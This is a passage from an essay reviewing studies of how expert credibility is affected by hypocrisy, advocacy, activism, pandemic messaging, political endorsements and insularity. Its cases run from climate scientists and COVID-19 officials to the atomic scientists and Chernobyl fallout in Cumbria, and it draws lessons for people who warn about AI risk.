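The credible researcher in those experiments had efficient appliances and a modest house, so he was consistent with his message without being extreme. The results are therefore about hypocrisy. Someone who follows the message to an extreme might seem even more sincere, or might seem sanctimonious. Sparkman and Attari (2020) tested this with 2,362 people in the US in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*.

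Participants read about Katherine Branner, presented as either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour. She recommended an electricity plan that used only renewable sources and cost about 10% more. In passing, she described her own life in one of three ways.

| Lifestyle | Energy efficiency of her home | Meat | Flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | bottom 5% | eats a lot | has made no effort to avoid it |
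| Somewhat sustainable | top 50% | has cut down | avoids it when she can |
| Highly sustainable | top 1% | eats no meat or cheese | always avoids it |

Branner clearly had the least influence when her lifestyle was unsustainable, and this reduced her influence much more when she was an expert than when she was a neighbour. A highly sustainable lifestyle gave her no more influence than a somewhat sustainable one, and her influence was marginally lower.

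Hypocrisy was clearly the bigger problem in this experiment. The evidence that people resented Branner's virtue is weaker, because her strict lifestyle might also have put them off by seeming impossible to copy. Still, she never criticised anyone else's habits, and a speaker who did might provoke much more resentment. Sparkman and Attari cite research in which patients expected doctors with very healthy lifestyles to judge them, and avoided those doctors.

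### Whether advocacy costs scientists credibility

Many climate scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear losing their reputation for objectivity. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear of losing other scientists' trust. In *Leveraging scientific credibility about Arctic sea ice trends*, Hall Jamieson and Hardy (2014) advised scientists in a polarised country to avoid advocacy, explain how they reached their conclusions and respect the audience's intelligence. But their pilot experiment tested a way of presenting evidence about sea ice, so it only weakly supports the advice to avoid advocacy.

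John Kotcher and four colleagues published the best-known test of whether advocacy damages a scientist's credibility in 2017. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read about an invented scientist, Dave Wilson, and saw a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The post had six versions, ranging from a report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a call for a specific policy. A co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust* that Wilson's credibility held up when he urged action in general and even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* calls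 that drop slight.

The nuclear exception suggests that people object to particular proposals rather than to scientists making proposals. But a Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and Kotcher's team did not test opinion articles, rallies, civil disobedience or partisan statements such as the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden. Participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the study, warning that it should not be "mistaken as a green light" to speak without thinking about the consequences.

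Controversial proposals don't always lower a scientist's credibility. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) covered four topics and compared 2,453 Americans' reactions to scientists who only gave information and scientists who also proposed a solution. According to the corrected figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), a controversial solution lowered credibility by 0.38 points for flu, raised it by 0.26 for severe weather and made almost no difference for climate change. People's guesses about whether the scientist wanted to serve the public or persuade it explained part of these effects, which fits the view that listeners care about motives.

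*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 Dutch people read a scientist's article about planting greenery in gardens. The version that openly urged readers to act scored slightly higher for credibility than the neutral one (5.3 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale). Few people feel strongly about this topic, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a scientist who wants to close an industry.

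### When the scientist is an activist

The newest experiments found that activism can make scientists seem less credible. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) distinguished advocacy, such as recommending a policy, from activism, such as joining a protest. In the first study, 491 Americans read about one environmental scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who gave talks and interviews. They rated the activist a little lower for competence (5.44 compared with 5.65 out of 7) and a little higher for hypocrisy. They thought the two scientists equally moral and friendly, and agreed with them about equally.

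The second study, with 636 people, used an arrest instead of rallies. The activist scientist had tried to block a railway carrying gas or plastic goods, while the other scientist taught classes and organised lectures.

| Rating | Not an activist | Arrested activist |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (out of 7) | 6.24 | 5.42 |
| Integrity (out of 7) | 5.98 | 5.33 |
| Benevolence (out of 7) | 6.07 | 5.07 |
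| Hypocrisy (out of 7) | 1.75 | 2.49 |
| Credibility of findings (out of 10) | 8.15 | 6.71 |
| Intention to act (out of 10) | 6.99 | 6.31 |
| Trust in others in the field (out of 7) | 5.52 | 5.13 |

The activist's ratings fell more for benevolence than for expertise, as did those of Koetke and colleagues' arrogant scientists. But here the credibility of the findings fell nearly as much as the scientist's own reputation, and some of the distrust spread to uninvolved colleagues. The losses were larger among people on the right and people with little trust in science, who are often the people a campaign most needs to persuade. Even so, the arrested scientist scored above the midpoint on every measure of trust.

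The comparison probably makes activism look more damaging than it is. Every participant read about both scientists, which made the contrast easier to notice. The scientist who was not an activist also had other virtues, such as answering questions openly and giving "evidence-based information". In the first study, the activist admitted to seeing no "strong divide" between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to be neutral. Some participants may have objected to that admission rather than to the rallies.

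The higher ratings for hypocrisy are odd, because neither activist did anything inconsistent with the message. The scale included an item about criticising others for things one does oneself, so participants may have assumed that an activist who blocks trains also buys plastic. If so, people can suspect activists of hypocrisy without knowing how they live.

### Disliking protesters and rejecting their cause

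*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that taking part in a protest did not make an environmental scientist less credible than endorsing it. The study showed 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests, and the scientist either took part, endorsed it or was absent. Trust in environmental scientists in general did not change, but the scientist's involvement did not increase support for the protesters or their demand.

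Thürmer and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment did not include a scientist who stayed out of politics altogether. A scientist who endorses a blockade may already have lost the support of people who object to blockades, so joining it does no further damage. Many participants may also have overlooked the scientist, since only 29% of those who read about one mentioned the scientist when they summarised the story. The two experiments can both be right if most of the damage comes from taking a side at all.

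Participants supported the blockaders much less than the marchers and saw them as far more radical. But opinion on drilling was about the same in both groups of participants, so disliking the blockaders evidently did not increase support for drilling. Donations to environmental charities differed only slightly.

Other experiments found that dislike of protesters does spread to their cause. *Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights campaigns and protests for and against conservative causes. Extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. Opinions on oil drilling may be harder to move because Americans have divided over it by party for years. AI has no such long history of partisan division, so a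 violent or very disruptive protest could do more harm to the cause of AI safety than the drilling experiment suggests.

Real protests also attract attention, an effect that an experiment cannot measure if everyone in it reads the same article. Dablander and colleagues cite a German study that surveyed people repeatedly and found that concern about climate change rose after protests, by similar amounts for lawful strikes and civil disobedience. They cite another study that links radical climate protests to more public support for moderate groups, the effect Rogers hopes for in AI. After the 2017 March for Science in the US, liberals' attitudes towards scientists improved, but conservatives' attitudes worsened.

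Attari and colleagues cite research finding that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to changes in public opinion. This supports McCoy in his dispute with Leicht, but the research was about other issues and doesn't show whether politicians would discount activists funded by AI safety donors.

### A carbon footprint for people who warn about AI

In AI, the closest equivalent to a climate advocate's large carbon footprint is working for, investing in or heavily using the companies one warns about. None of these climate experiments tested such a speaker, but by analogy, an Anthropic employee who warns of extinction would probably lose a good deal of credibility but much less support for the policy they recommend.

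The employee's position is worse than the climate researcher's in two ways. A skilled engineer may speed up the technology they fear, whereas one person's home energy use makes almost no difference to the climate. The employee also has a financial conflict of interest, which high energy use does not create. But the employee's job, unlike the researcher's energy use, gives them relevant knowledge, so listeners might trust their expertise more even if they trust their integrity less.

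Whether the employee looks like a hypocrite also depends on what they ask for. Attari's researcher told other people to save energy and didn't do it himself. An AI executive who builds AI systems while saying that nobody should is also going against their own advice, but one who asks for safety rules that would bind every company, including their own, is not. Heavy use of chatbots should matter less than what the executive does in either case, unless the speaker tells other people to give them up.

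If audiences judge AI researchers as they judged the reformed climate researcher in the study of reform, someone who resigns or sells their shares could recover much of their lost credibility, even after years in the industry. But the climate researcher had not grown rich from his old habits, and audiences may be less forgiving of someone who warns about AI risk after making a fortune from AI.

People who warn about AI risk should face less public resentment for seeming morally superior than vegetarians do. They mainly blame the companies that build AI, so most listeners have no behaviour of their own to defend. Engineers at those companies do, and they may be the most likely to call the warners self-righteous. Ordinary users would also have behaviour to defend if campaigners started telling them that using a chatbot was wrong.

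## Public health: what happened when experts claimed too much authority

The COVID-19 pandemic gave public health officials unusual power over daily life in 2020. They advised people where to go and what to wear, and governments turned much of that advice into rules. Critics say officials lost the public's trust by hiding their reasons, sounding surer than the evidence allowed and taking political sides. People who warn about AI could make the same mistakes, since they also want governments to act before the evidence is complete. Many of these critics spoke up long after the events, when people already had firm views about the pandemic, so the experts' original statements are a better place to start.

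### The advice against wearing masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. CBS News' *Amid Growing Coronavirus Concerns* quotes him as writing that masks were "NOT effective" at keeping the general public from catching the virus, but that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. These claims must have looked contradictory to many readers, though they could both be true, since a nurse spends all day close to infected patients and knows how to fit a mask.

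Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, repeated the advice in a television interview published on 8 March. "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask," he said, according to CBS News' *March 2020* (2020). He said that masks block some droplets but protect people less than they think, and that wearers tend to touch their faces. He also said that if healthy people bought masks, there might not be enough for those who needed them.

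The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed the advice on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* asked people to cover their faces in places where they could not easily keep their distance, such as grocery stores. The agency said recent studies had found that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Two of the seven studies it listed had come out within the previous week, but another, a disputed report from Germany, had appeared in January. The agency recommended only cloth coverings and still reserved surgical masks and N95 respirators for health workers, so people following the new advice would not compete with hospitals for supplies.

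Adams defended the earlier advice as based on "the best evidence at the time", Courthouse News reported. He also admitted the government's guidance had confused people, according to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*. At the same news conference, President Trump said he would not wear a mask himself.

In June Fauci said that experts had not recommended masks earlier because of the shortage, The Hill reported. Gizmodo took him to mean that he had known masks worked, and wrote, "Simply put, Fauci lied." By the first anniversary of the television interview, Trump and his supporters had seized on it as an early blunder, according to DeMarche (2021).

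Fauci mentioned the mask shortage in March, so he did not hide it. Officials' certainty is harder to defend, because they had little evidence that masks protected the public but spoke as if they had good evidence that masks did not. People who later learned how worried officials were about supplies could reasonably suspect them of making that claim to stop the public from buying masks. Officials could have said that masks might help a little, that nobody knew how much, and that nurses needed them more.

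### Whether the reversal lowered trust

Surveys from the time found little sign that the change of advice itself damaged trust. Merkley and Loewen (2020), in *Anti-intellectualism and the Mass Public's Response to the Covid-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 27,615 Canadians between March and July 2020. After allowing for existing trends, they found no significant difference in trust in experts between people who answered before and after the CDC's announcement, or before and after Canada's own health agency recommended masks in May. *Trusting Scientists More Than the Government*, from the Carsey School of Public Policy, reports that trust in science agencies such as the CDC fell by five points in New Hampshire between March and April, but the change was not statistically significant.

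Both sets of comparisons cover the weeks around the new advice, so they don't show how people reacted in June, when Fauci's explanation gave them more reason to feel that officials had been managing them.

A later experiment suggests which kinds of behaviour most reduce trust in scientists. *'Follow the science'* (Seyd, Hamm and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the US in February 2022. Half of them saw pairs of imaginary scientists who advised the government on COVID-19, and chose which one they would trust more for information. The researchers varied eight features of the scientists at once.

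| Better description | Worse description | Difference in trust (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Does high-quality work | Does low-quality work | 27 |
| Considers the evidence alone | Adjusts decisions to politicians' beliefs | 21 |
| In touch with everyday life and people like you | Not in touch | 14 |
| Very concerned with ordinary people's lives | Not very concerned | 13 |
| Always admits when evidence contradicts past claims | Rarely admits it | 12 |
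| Publishes all data | Publishes none | 10 |

Being out of touch, which is close to what critics mean by insularity, mattered about half as much as poor work. Bending to politicians mattered more. Participants had to weigh all the features together, so the results are more realistic than those of an experiment that draws attention to only one.

In the same survey, people who strongly agreed that scientists' predictions about infections had often been wrong trusted scientists 1.9 points less, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who strongly disagreed. People who thought scientists never followed the pandemic rules themselves trusted them 3.3 points less than people who thought they nearly always did. These are correlations, and people who already distrust scientists may be quicker to remember their errors. But they fit the climate experiments in which hypocrisy did so much harm, and they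 suggest that people who make confident forecasts about AI could lose trust if those forecasts turn out to be wrong.

### The letter supporting protests

Health workers took a more openly political position after police killed George Floyd in May 2020 and large protests against racism began. Infectious disease specialists at the University of Washington helped write an open letter, which is reprinted in full in KVIA's *Over 1,000 health professionals sign a letter saying, Don't shut down protests*. The letter's 1,288 signatories included "community stakeholders" as well as health professionals, so the number overstates how many experts signed.

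The writers feared that officials would use the virus as an excuse to break up the protests. They argued that racism was a deadly threat to public health. They pointed out that police killed Black people at twice the rate of white people, and that Black people were more likely to catch COVID-19. "We do not condemn these gatherings as risky for COVID-19 transmission," they wrote. They still urged protesters to wear masks, keep six feet apart where possible and stay at home if ill, and they told health services to prepare for more infections.

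They did not extend this tolerance to protests against stay-at-home orders. A month earlier, experts had publicly condemned the armed and mostly white protesters who entered Michigan's state capitol to oppose the orders. The letter's writers called protests against the orders "rooted in white nationalism" and said the response to the new protests "must be wholly different".

The conservative news site The Daily Wire reported in *'Dozens' Of Public Health Experts Sign Letter Approving Protests Amid Pandemic* that the experts had given protesters the "green light" to flout social distancing. The article left out the letter's advice about masks and distance, but readers could have taken offence at an accurate summary too. The virus spreads in the same way whatever a crowd believes, and the experts were using their medical authority to judge which cause justified the risk. They had also accused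 many of the people they were asking to stay at home of racism. The letter is therefore a clear example of experts appearing to claim moral superiority.

Whether the letter lowered trust is much less certain. Republicans' confidence in scientists did fall between April and November 2020, but so much else happened in those months that surveys cannot isolate the letter's effect. To do that, researchers would have to show the letter to some people and not to others.

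### An experiment on taking sides

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports a preregistered online experiment conducted the following summer with 4,260 US adults. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, and saw a screenshot of the editorial. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Trump.

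The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers usually vary.

| Measure | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | -0.854 | +0.108 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | -0.633 | +0.045 (not significant) |
| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | -0.285 | +0.048 (not significant) |
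| US scientists are well informed | -0.130 | +0.049 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | -0.161 | +0.016 (not significant) |
| Human-caused climate change is real | -0.023 (not significant) | +0.015 (not significant) |

Trump supporters who had not read about *Nature*'s endorsement already thought the journal less well informed than Biden supporters did, and reading about it made that gap about three and a half times as wide. Participants could also ask for articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading fast. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, and reading about it reduced that share by 14 percentage points.

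Trump supporters' trust in US scientists also fell, but only by between a seventh and a quarter as much as their trust in *Nature*. The endorsement made Biden supporters think *Nature* was slightly better informed, but did not significantly raise their trust in US scientists. It had no clear effect on how participants compared the two candidates.

The last row of the table suggests that distrust of a messenger does not always spread to the message. Participants read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had learned of the endorsement were about as likely to accept human-caused climate change as those who had not. But many Americans made up their minds about climate change years ago, and distrust may weaken a warning about AI more if people are hearing it for the first time. People who stop reading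 a source will also miss its later warnings.

Zhang measured trust only once, immediately after people read the text, so the effect may have faded. The effect was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. This suggests that the news itself changed their opinion of the journal, and not only reminded them of an old grievance.

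Despite this result, scientists may not have to avoid politics altogether. The fictional climate scientist in Kotcher's study kept most of his credibility when he argued for policies. In the 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues, 49% of people agreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 23% disagreed. Endorsing a candidate is different because half the audience then sees the expert as being on the other side. An AI researcher therefore probably takes a greater risk by endorsing a candidate than by endorsing a bill.

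### People who distrust experts in general

Some people resist expert advice no matter what the experts have done. Political scientists call this anti-intellectualism, a general distrust of experts and intellectuals. The historian Richard Hofstadter popularized the idea and linked it to the belief that an ordinary person's plain sense is at least as good as formal knowledge. Merkley and Loewen left that belief out of their definition because people distrust experts for many reasons, including religion and party loyalty.

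Researchers measured distrust of experts by asking Canadians how far they trusted doctors, scientists, economists, professors, "experts" and Canada's public health agency. They combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest distrust. The average Canadian scored 0.36, and only a tenth scored above 0.59.

Masks were a good test because experts changed their advice while the surveys were running. In April 2020, people at all levels of the scale were about equally likely to wear one. By early July, mask use had risen from 21% to 81% among people who trusted experts most, but only to 46% among those who scored 0.65 on the scale, and it had not risen among the most distrustful. Being on the political left or right made no such difference.

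People who distrust health experts predictably ignore their advice, but they might also have come to distrust experts because they hated the rules. Merkley and Loewen partly addressed this possibility by interviewing 4,910 people twice. Between the two interviews, mask use rose by 23 points among the most trusting and by 7 among people with high distrust. They could not randomly assign distrust, so another trait may still explain some of the difference.

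Science-related populism is a narrower idea, the belief that virtuous ordinary people are in conflict with an academic elite and that the people, not the elite, should decide what science studies and what counts as true. Niels Mede, who co-led the 68-country survey, helped develop the standard questionnaire for measuring it. The questionnaire has eight statements, two on each of four themes: the goodness of ordinary people, the selfishness of scientists, the public's right to influence research, and the value of common sense compared with scientific studies. A respondent's score is the lowest of the four theme averages, so someone who thinks scientists are selfish but still wants them to run their own research does not count as a populist.

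The distinction matters because science populists object to the authority that experts claim and might soften if experts claimed less, while people who distrust experts for religious reasons might not. In *Anti-intellectualism amid the COVID-19 pandemic*, Chen, Long and colleagues used the theory of science-related populism to sort hostile tweets about Fauci. Some set scientists against the people, some attacked scientists' knowledge and some attacked their motives. Attacks on motives were the most common, which supports the view that suspicion of what experts want does more damage than dislike of how they talk. But people who post hostile tweets are not typical of the public.

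### Trust in scientists by party since 2020

Americans' confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic, mostly among Republicans. These figures from Kennedy and Kikuchi show the percentage of people with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86 | 82 | 91 |
| April 2020 | 87 | 85 | 91 |
| November 2020 | 84 | 77 | 91 |
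| December 2021 | 77 | 63 | 90 |
| September 2022 | 77 | 63 | 89 |
| October 2023 | 73 | 61 | 86 |
| October 2024 | 76 | 66 | 88 |
| October 2025 | 77 | 65 | 90 |

Republicans' confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. It had fallen by only eight points by November 2020, after the mask reversal, the protest letter and *Nature*'s endorsement. It fell by the other 14 during the following year, when Americans were arguing about vaccines and mandates. The earlier episodes may have had a delayed effect because critics kept bringing them up, but they are unlikely to explain most of the fall.

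Kennedy and Kikuchi report that public confidence fell between 2020 and 2023 in all eight groups Pew asked about, not just in scientists. *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes a longer series of surveys, in which the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community has stayed above 80% for 50 years. The share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022. Many people seem to have become less enthusiastic about scientists without turning against them.

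Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) found a further drop. The share of Americans who agreed that scientists are trustworthy fell from 67% in 2023 to 59% in 2024, and the share who agreed that they are competent fell from 77% to 70%. This drop partly overlaps with the low point in Pew's figures, which have since recovered a little.

### Whether politicians caused the decline

Politicians may have done more than experts to turn Republicans against health agencies. Hamilton and Safford (2021), in *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline of Trust in Science Agencies*, surveyed people in New Hampshire three times in 2020. In March, 74% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats trusted science agencies such as the CDC for information about the coronavirus. By July, trust had fallen to 25% among Republicans and risen to 89% among Democrats.

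Over the same months Trump turned against the CDC. In February he tweeted that it was "doing a great job". In April he claimed that journalists had misquoted its director, who had warned of a difficult second wave. On 8 July he attacked its "very tough & expensive guidelines" for reopening schools and shared with his 80 million followers an accusation that the agency was lying. The CDC said fairly little in public during this period, so the collapse in trust is unlikely to have happened because the agency became more arrogant.

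Canadians also went through a reversal on masks, but their political leaders did not fight over the virus as American leaders did, and Merkley and Loewen found that trust in experts stayed fairly steady. This suggests that the reversal alone was not enough to destroy trust.

The New Hampshire evidence has gaps, however. The surveys did not record what people had heard from Trump. The protest letter and Fauci's explanation of the mask advice also came between the April and July surveys, and both could have angered Republicans without bothering Democrats. Republican trust was unusually high before it fell. Only 57% of the state's Republicans had trusted such agencies about the Zika virus in 2016, and Trump's early praise may have raised trust by April. Highly educated partisans usually follow their leaders' messages most closely, which should make the gap between the parties widest among graduates,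 but Hamilton and Safford found it narrowest among them.

Politicians' attacks and experts' mistakes probably reinforced each other. Trump's allies could use Fauci's interview against him because something he said in it turned out to be wrong, and conservative media could quote the protest letter almost word for word. But politicians can also attack experts who have made no mistakes like these. The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026 could therefore turn Republican voters against people who warn about AI, even if those people speak modestly.

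### Whether tone can reach people who distrust experts

Merkley and Loewen doubt that information from experts will persuade people who deeply distrust experts, and they recommend a wider range of trusted messengers. They did not test whether other messengers or a different tone would work better. In their experiment with news headlines, the people who trusted experts most were seven points more likely to choose a story if the headline featured an expert. This preference disappeared around the middle of the trust scale, but even the most distrustful people did not avoid such stories. Distrustful people will therefore probably still come across some experts, and may notice whether those experts treat them with respect.

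Most people who lost trust in experts in 2020 had not always distrusted them. In March of that year, three-quarters of New Hampshire's Republicans trusted the CDC. Humility from experts might win some of these people back, but the experiments on humility used fictional scientists, so their results may not apply to real experts whom a president has attacked.

Visible independence from politicians may help more than a gentler manner. In Seyd and colleagues' experiment, independence was worth 21 points, compared with 12 for admitting mistakes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) reports a similar preference. In its February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, people were significantly more confident in career scientists at agencies such as the CDC than in the agencies' leaders to give them trustworthy information.

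Independence does not help a speaker persuade people who take their opinion of scientists from politicians they support. For these people, who speaks probably matters more than how they word the message. Steve Bannon, who helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws, may persuade Republicans whom Geoffrey Hinton cannot, even though Bannon is no humbler than Hinton.

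## Nuclear weapons and power: closed expertise and public alliances

Within three months of Hiroshima, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb were campaigning about its dangers. They are the closest precedent for AI researchers who warn about AI, because they had also built the technology they feared. Two later nuclear cases are more relevant to insularity. In one, British government scientists misjudged radioactive fallout and ignored the farmers who lived with it. In the other, American peace activists won over most of the public. In all these cases, people's achievements are harder to establish than their actions.

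### The atomic scientists' campaign

In July 1945 scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb, petitioned President Truman, arguing that the US could not justify atomic attacks on Japan unless it first published its peace terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. After the bombings the War Department asked the scientists to say as little as possible. They stayed quiet in public for two months, according to Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate history thesis.

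The scientists broke their silence over the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a commission to control atomic energy. Truman urged Congress to pass it on 3 October 1945. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that military officers could have held the commission's two most powerful posts in some circumstances, and that scientists who shared atomic information could have gone to prison for up to five years. Representative May, one of the bill's sponsors, allowed a single day of hearings. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified in favour.

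The physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress. Scientists from the project's laboratories founded a national federation there, with a small office and one secretary. It had about 3,000 members at its height, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements*. The scientists lectured to citizens' groups, gave radio broadcasts and published a book called *One World or None*. They also found allies outside science, including a veterans' organisation, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the League of Women Voters and a large federation of trade unions.

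The campaign had quick results. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that the House committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", began overhauling the bill. May added a day of hearings, at which Szilard testified, and Truman later withdrew his support. A Senate committee then spent most of November and December learning nuclear physics with scientists' help. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, sponsored a replacement bill, which Truman signed in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. The act gave control to a civilian commission.

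### How much being insiders helped

The scientists' protests contributed to the extra hearing and the revision of the bill. Their influence on the final Act is harder to judge, because Truman's own adviser had listed the first bill's faults, many Americans disliked military control on principle, and the public was tired of war. The victory was also partial, since the armed forces got a committee to liaise with the commission, and the president could order the commission to hand over weapons. Drueding adds that Congress modified the bill as fear of the Soviet Union grew, and that opponents portrayed scientists who objected as potential spies.

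The scientists gained access to senators because they had built the bomb and few other people could explain how it worked. But their expertise can't explain why they won, because other insiders disagreed with them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer thought the May-Johnson bill acceptable. These three were among the most eminent scientists on the project, and they stayed out of the movement, whose members were mostly young and unknown. Only six of the 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older.

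The young scientists were opposing a specific bill, and their allies included organizations with voters in every state. They were also open about their own interest in defeating the bill. Szilard and a colleague told Congress that its secrecy rules would keep young people out of atomic research. This interest doesn't seem to have reduced public support for them, perhaps because nobody expected to get rich from it.

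Their standing did much less for the goal they cared about most, an international system to control atomic energy. They advised policy groups and lobbied the public, and the US proposed a plan they liked to the United Nations. The talks ended in deadlock, and the farmers and veterans who could put pressure on Congress had no such influence over Stalin.

The movement had largely collapsed by 1950, which Drueding blames on money trouble and anti-communism. In 1946 its public information committee fired its head. FBI documents indicate that the aim was to remove possible communist influence, although the committee denied this. Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon's committee, spent years under suspicion of associating with spies. The movement began telling its members to separate political opinions from scientific facts. Its opponents had questioned the scientists' loyalty more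 than their manners, and greater modesty would not have settled doubts about loyalty.

In 1965, Oppenheimer said that when he had remarked that physicists had "known sin", he meant pride: "We had the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man." But he was speaking of the people who built the bomb, many of whom never joined the campaign.

### The sheep farmers and the fallout from Chernobyl

In May 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor accident, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the sky onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. British government scientists had to judge how the caesium would behave there, and officials made a series of confident statements about it. Brian Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, studied what followed through long interviews with hill sheep farmers.

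| What officials said | What happened |
|---|---|
| The fallout would have negligible effects | On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas |
| The ban would last about three weeks | The government extended it indefinitely, and 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote |
| Farmers should keep their lambs until contamination fell | It stayed high, and farmers who waited lost compensation |
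| The caesium came from Chernobyl | Officials later attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl |

The first three statements were based on a mistake about soil. Scientists had studied caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it chemically so that plants cannot take it up. They expected lambs to eat contaminated grass once, after which the caesium would stay in the soil. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium remains mobile, so grass roots took it up again and each new growth recontaminated the lambs. The scientists took about two years to recognise this.

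The farmers could have corrected much of what officials got wrong about sheep farming, though not the chemistry. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, not realising that there was so little of it that a whole flock would strip it in days. Another official expected contamination to fall when the sheep ate imported feed such as straw, but one farmer told Wynne, "I've never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw".

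The clearest example is an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on fenced plots and planned to compare the sheep on each. Farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

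Some experts had been shut out too. Ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government, but that the physical scientists who dominated the official advisory system ignored them. Wynne thought the question of who knew what was extremely complex. If the ecologists were right, officials failed to properly consult either other scientists about the soil or farmers about the sheep.

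### Why the farmers stopped believing the scientists

Many farmers came to suspect that the caesium was not from Chernobyl. The worst-affected land was close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex that was called Windscale when one of its reactors caught fire in 1957. The authorities had kept much about that fire secret. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the scientists in 1986, many talked about the fire.

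The scientists had a good argument against the suspicion. One form of caesium decays much faster than another, so fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained the two in a different ratio from older material. But the scientists presented this evidence as if it ruled out Sellafield as a source, and later admitted that half of the caesium came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. When farmers asked for measurements taken on the high hills before Chernobyl, the ministry sent figures from after the accident, and then figures from the coast. Some farmers concluded that officials were hiding the data, and others that nobody had collected any.

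They also watched the measurements being made on their own land. One farmer recalled that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test one day, but only three failed when the inspector tested them again. Such variation is normal in fieldwork, but it was hard to reconcile with the certainty of the official announcements. A farmers' union representative said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

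The failed predictions and the failed experiment are well documented, but the causes of the distrust are harder to separate. Wynne argues that the scientists threatened the farmers' identity as specialists by treating their knowledge as worthless. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Woolly thinking in the field*) was sceptical of that reading. A simpler explanation is that people stop believing forecasters who are repeatedly wrong, never admit it and cost them money, especially after 30 years of secrecy at the plant next door. But Wynne noticed that the farmers were cautious when they criticised the science and blunt when they criticised the scientists' ignorance of farming, which suggests that the scientists' insularity also contributed to the distrust.

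Few of the farmers said any of this in public. Some had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and others felt unable to argue with experts. Wynne thought an attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows". Surveys of trust in scientists could miss similar private doubt.

This is the strongest case in which insularity made experts wrong as well as unpopular. A humbler announcement based on the clay model would still have misled the farmers about their lambs, but the farmers might have been less willing to risk their income on it.

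### Doctors and the nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, the American doctors' group Physicians for Social Responsibility described what a nuclear attack would do to a city's people and hospitals. It argued that prevention was the only treatment, because medicine could do almost nothing for the survivors. An international federation led by American and Soviet doctors won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, although critics suspected the Soviet members of serving their government's propaganda.

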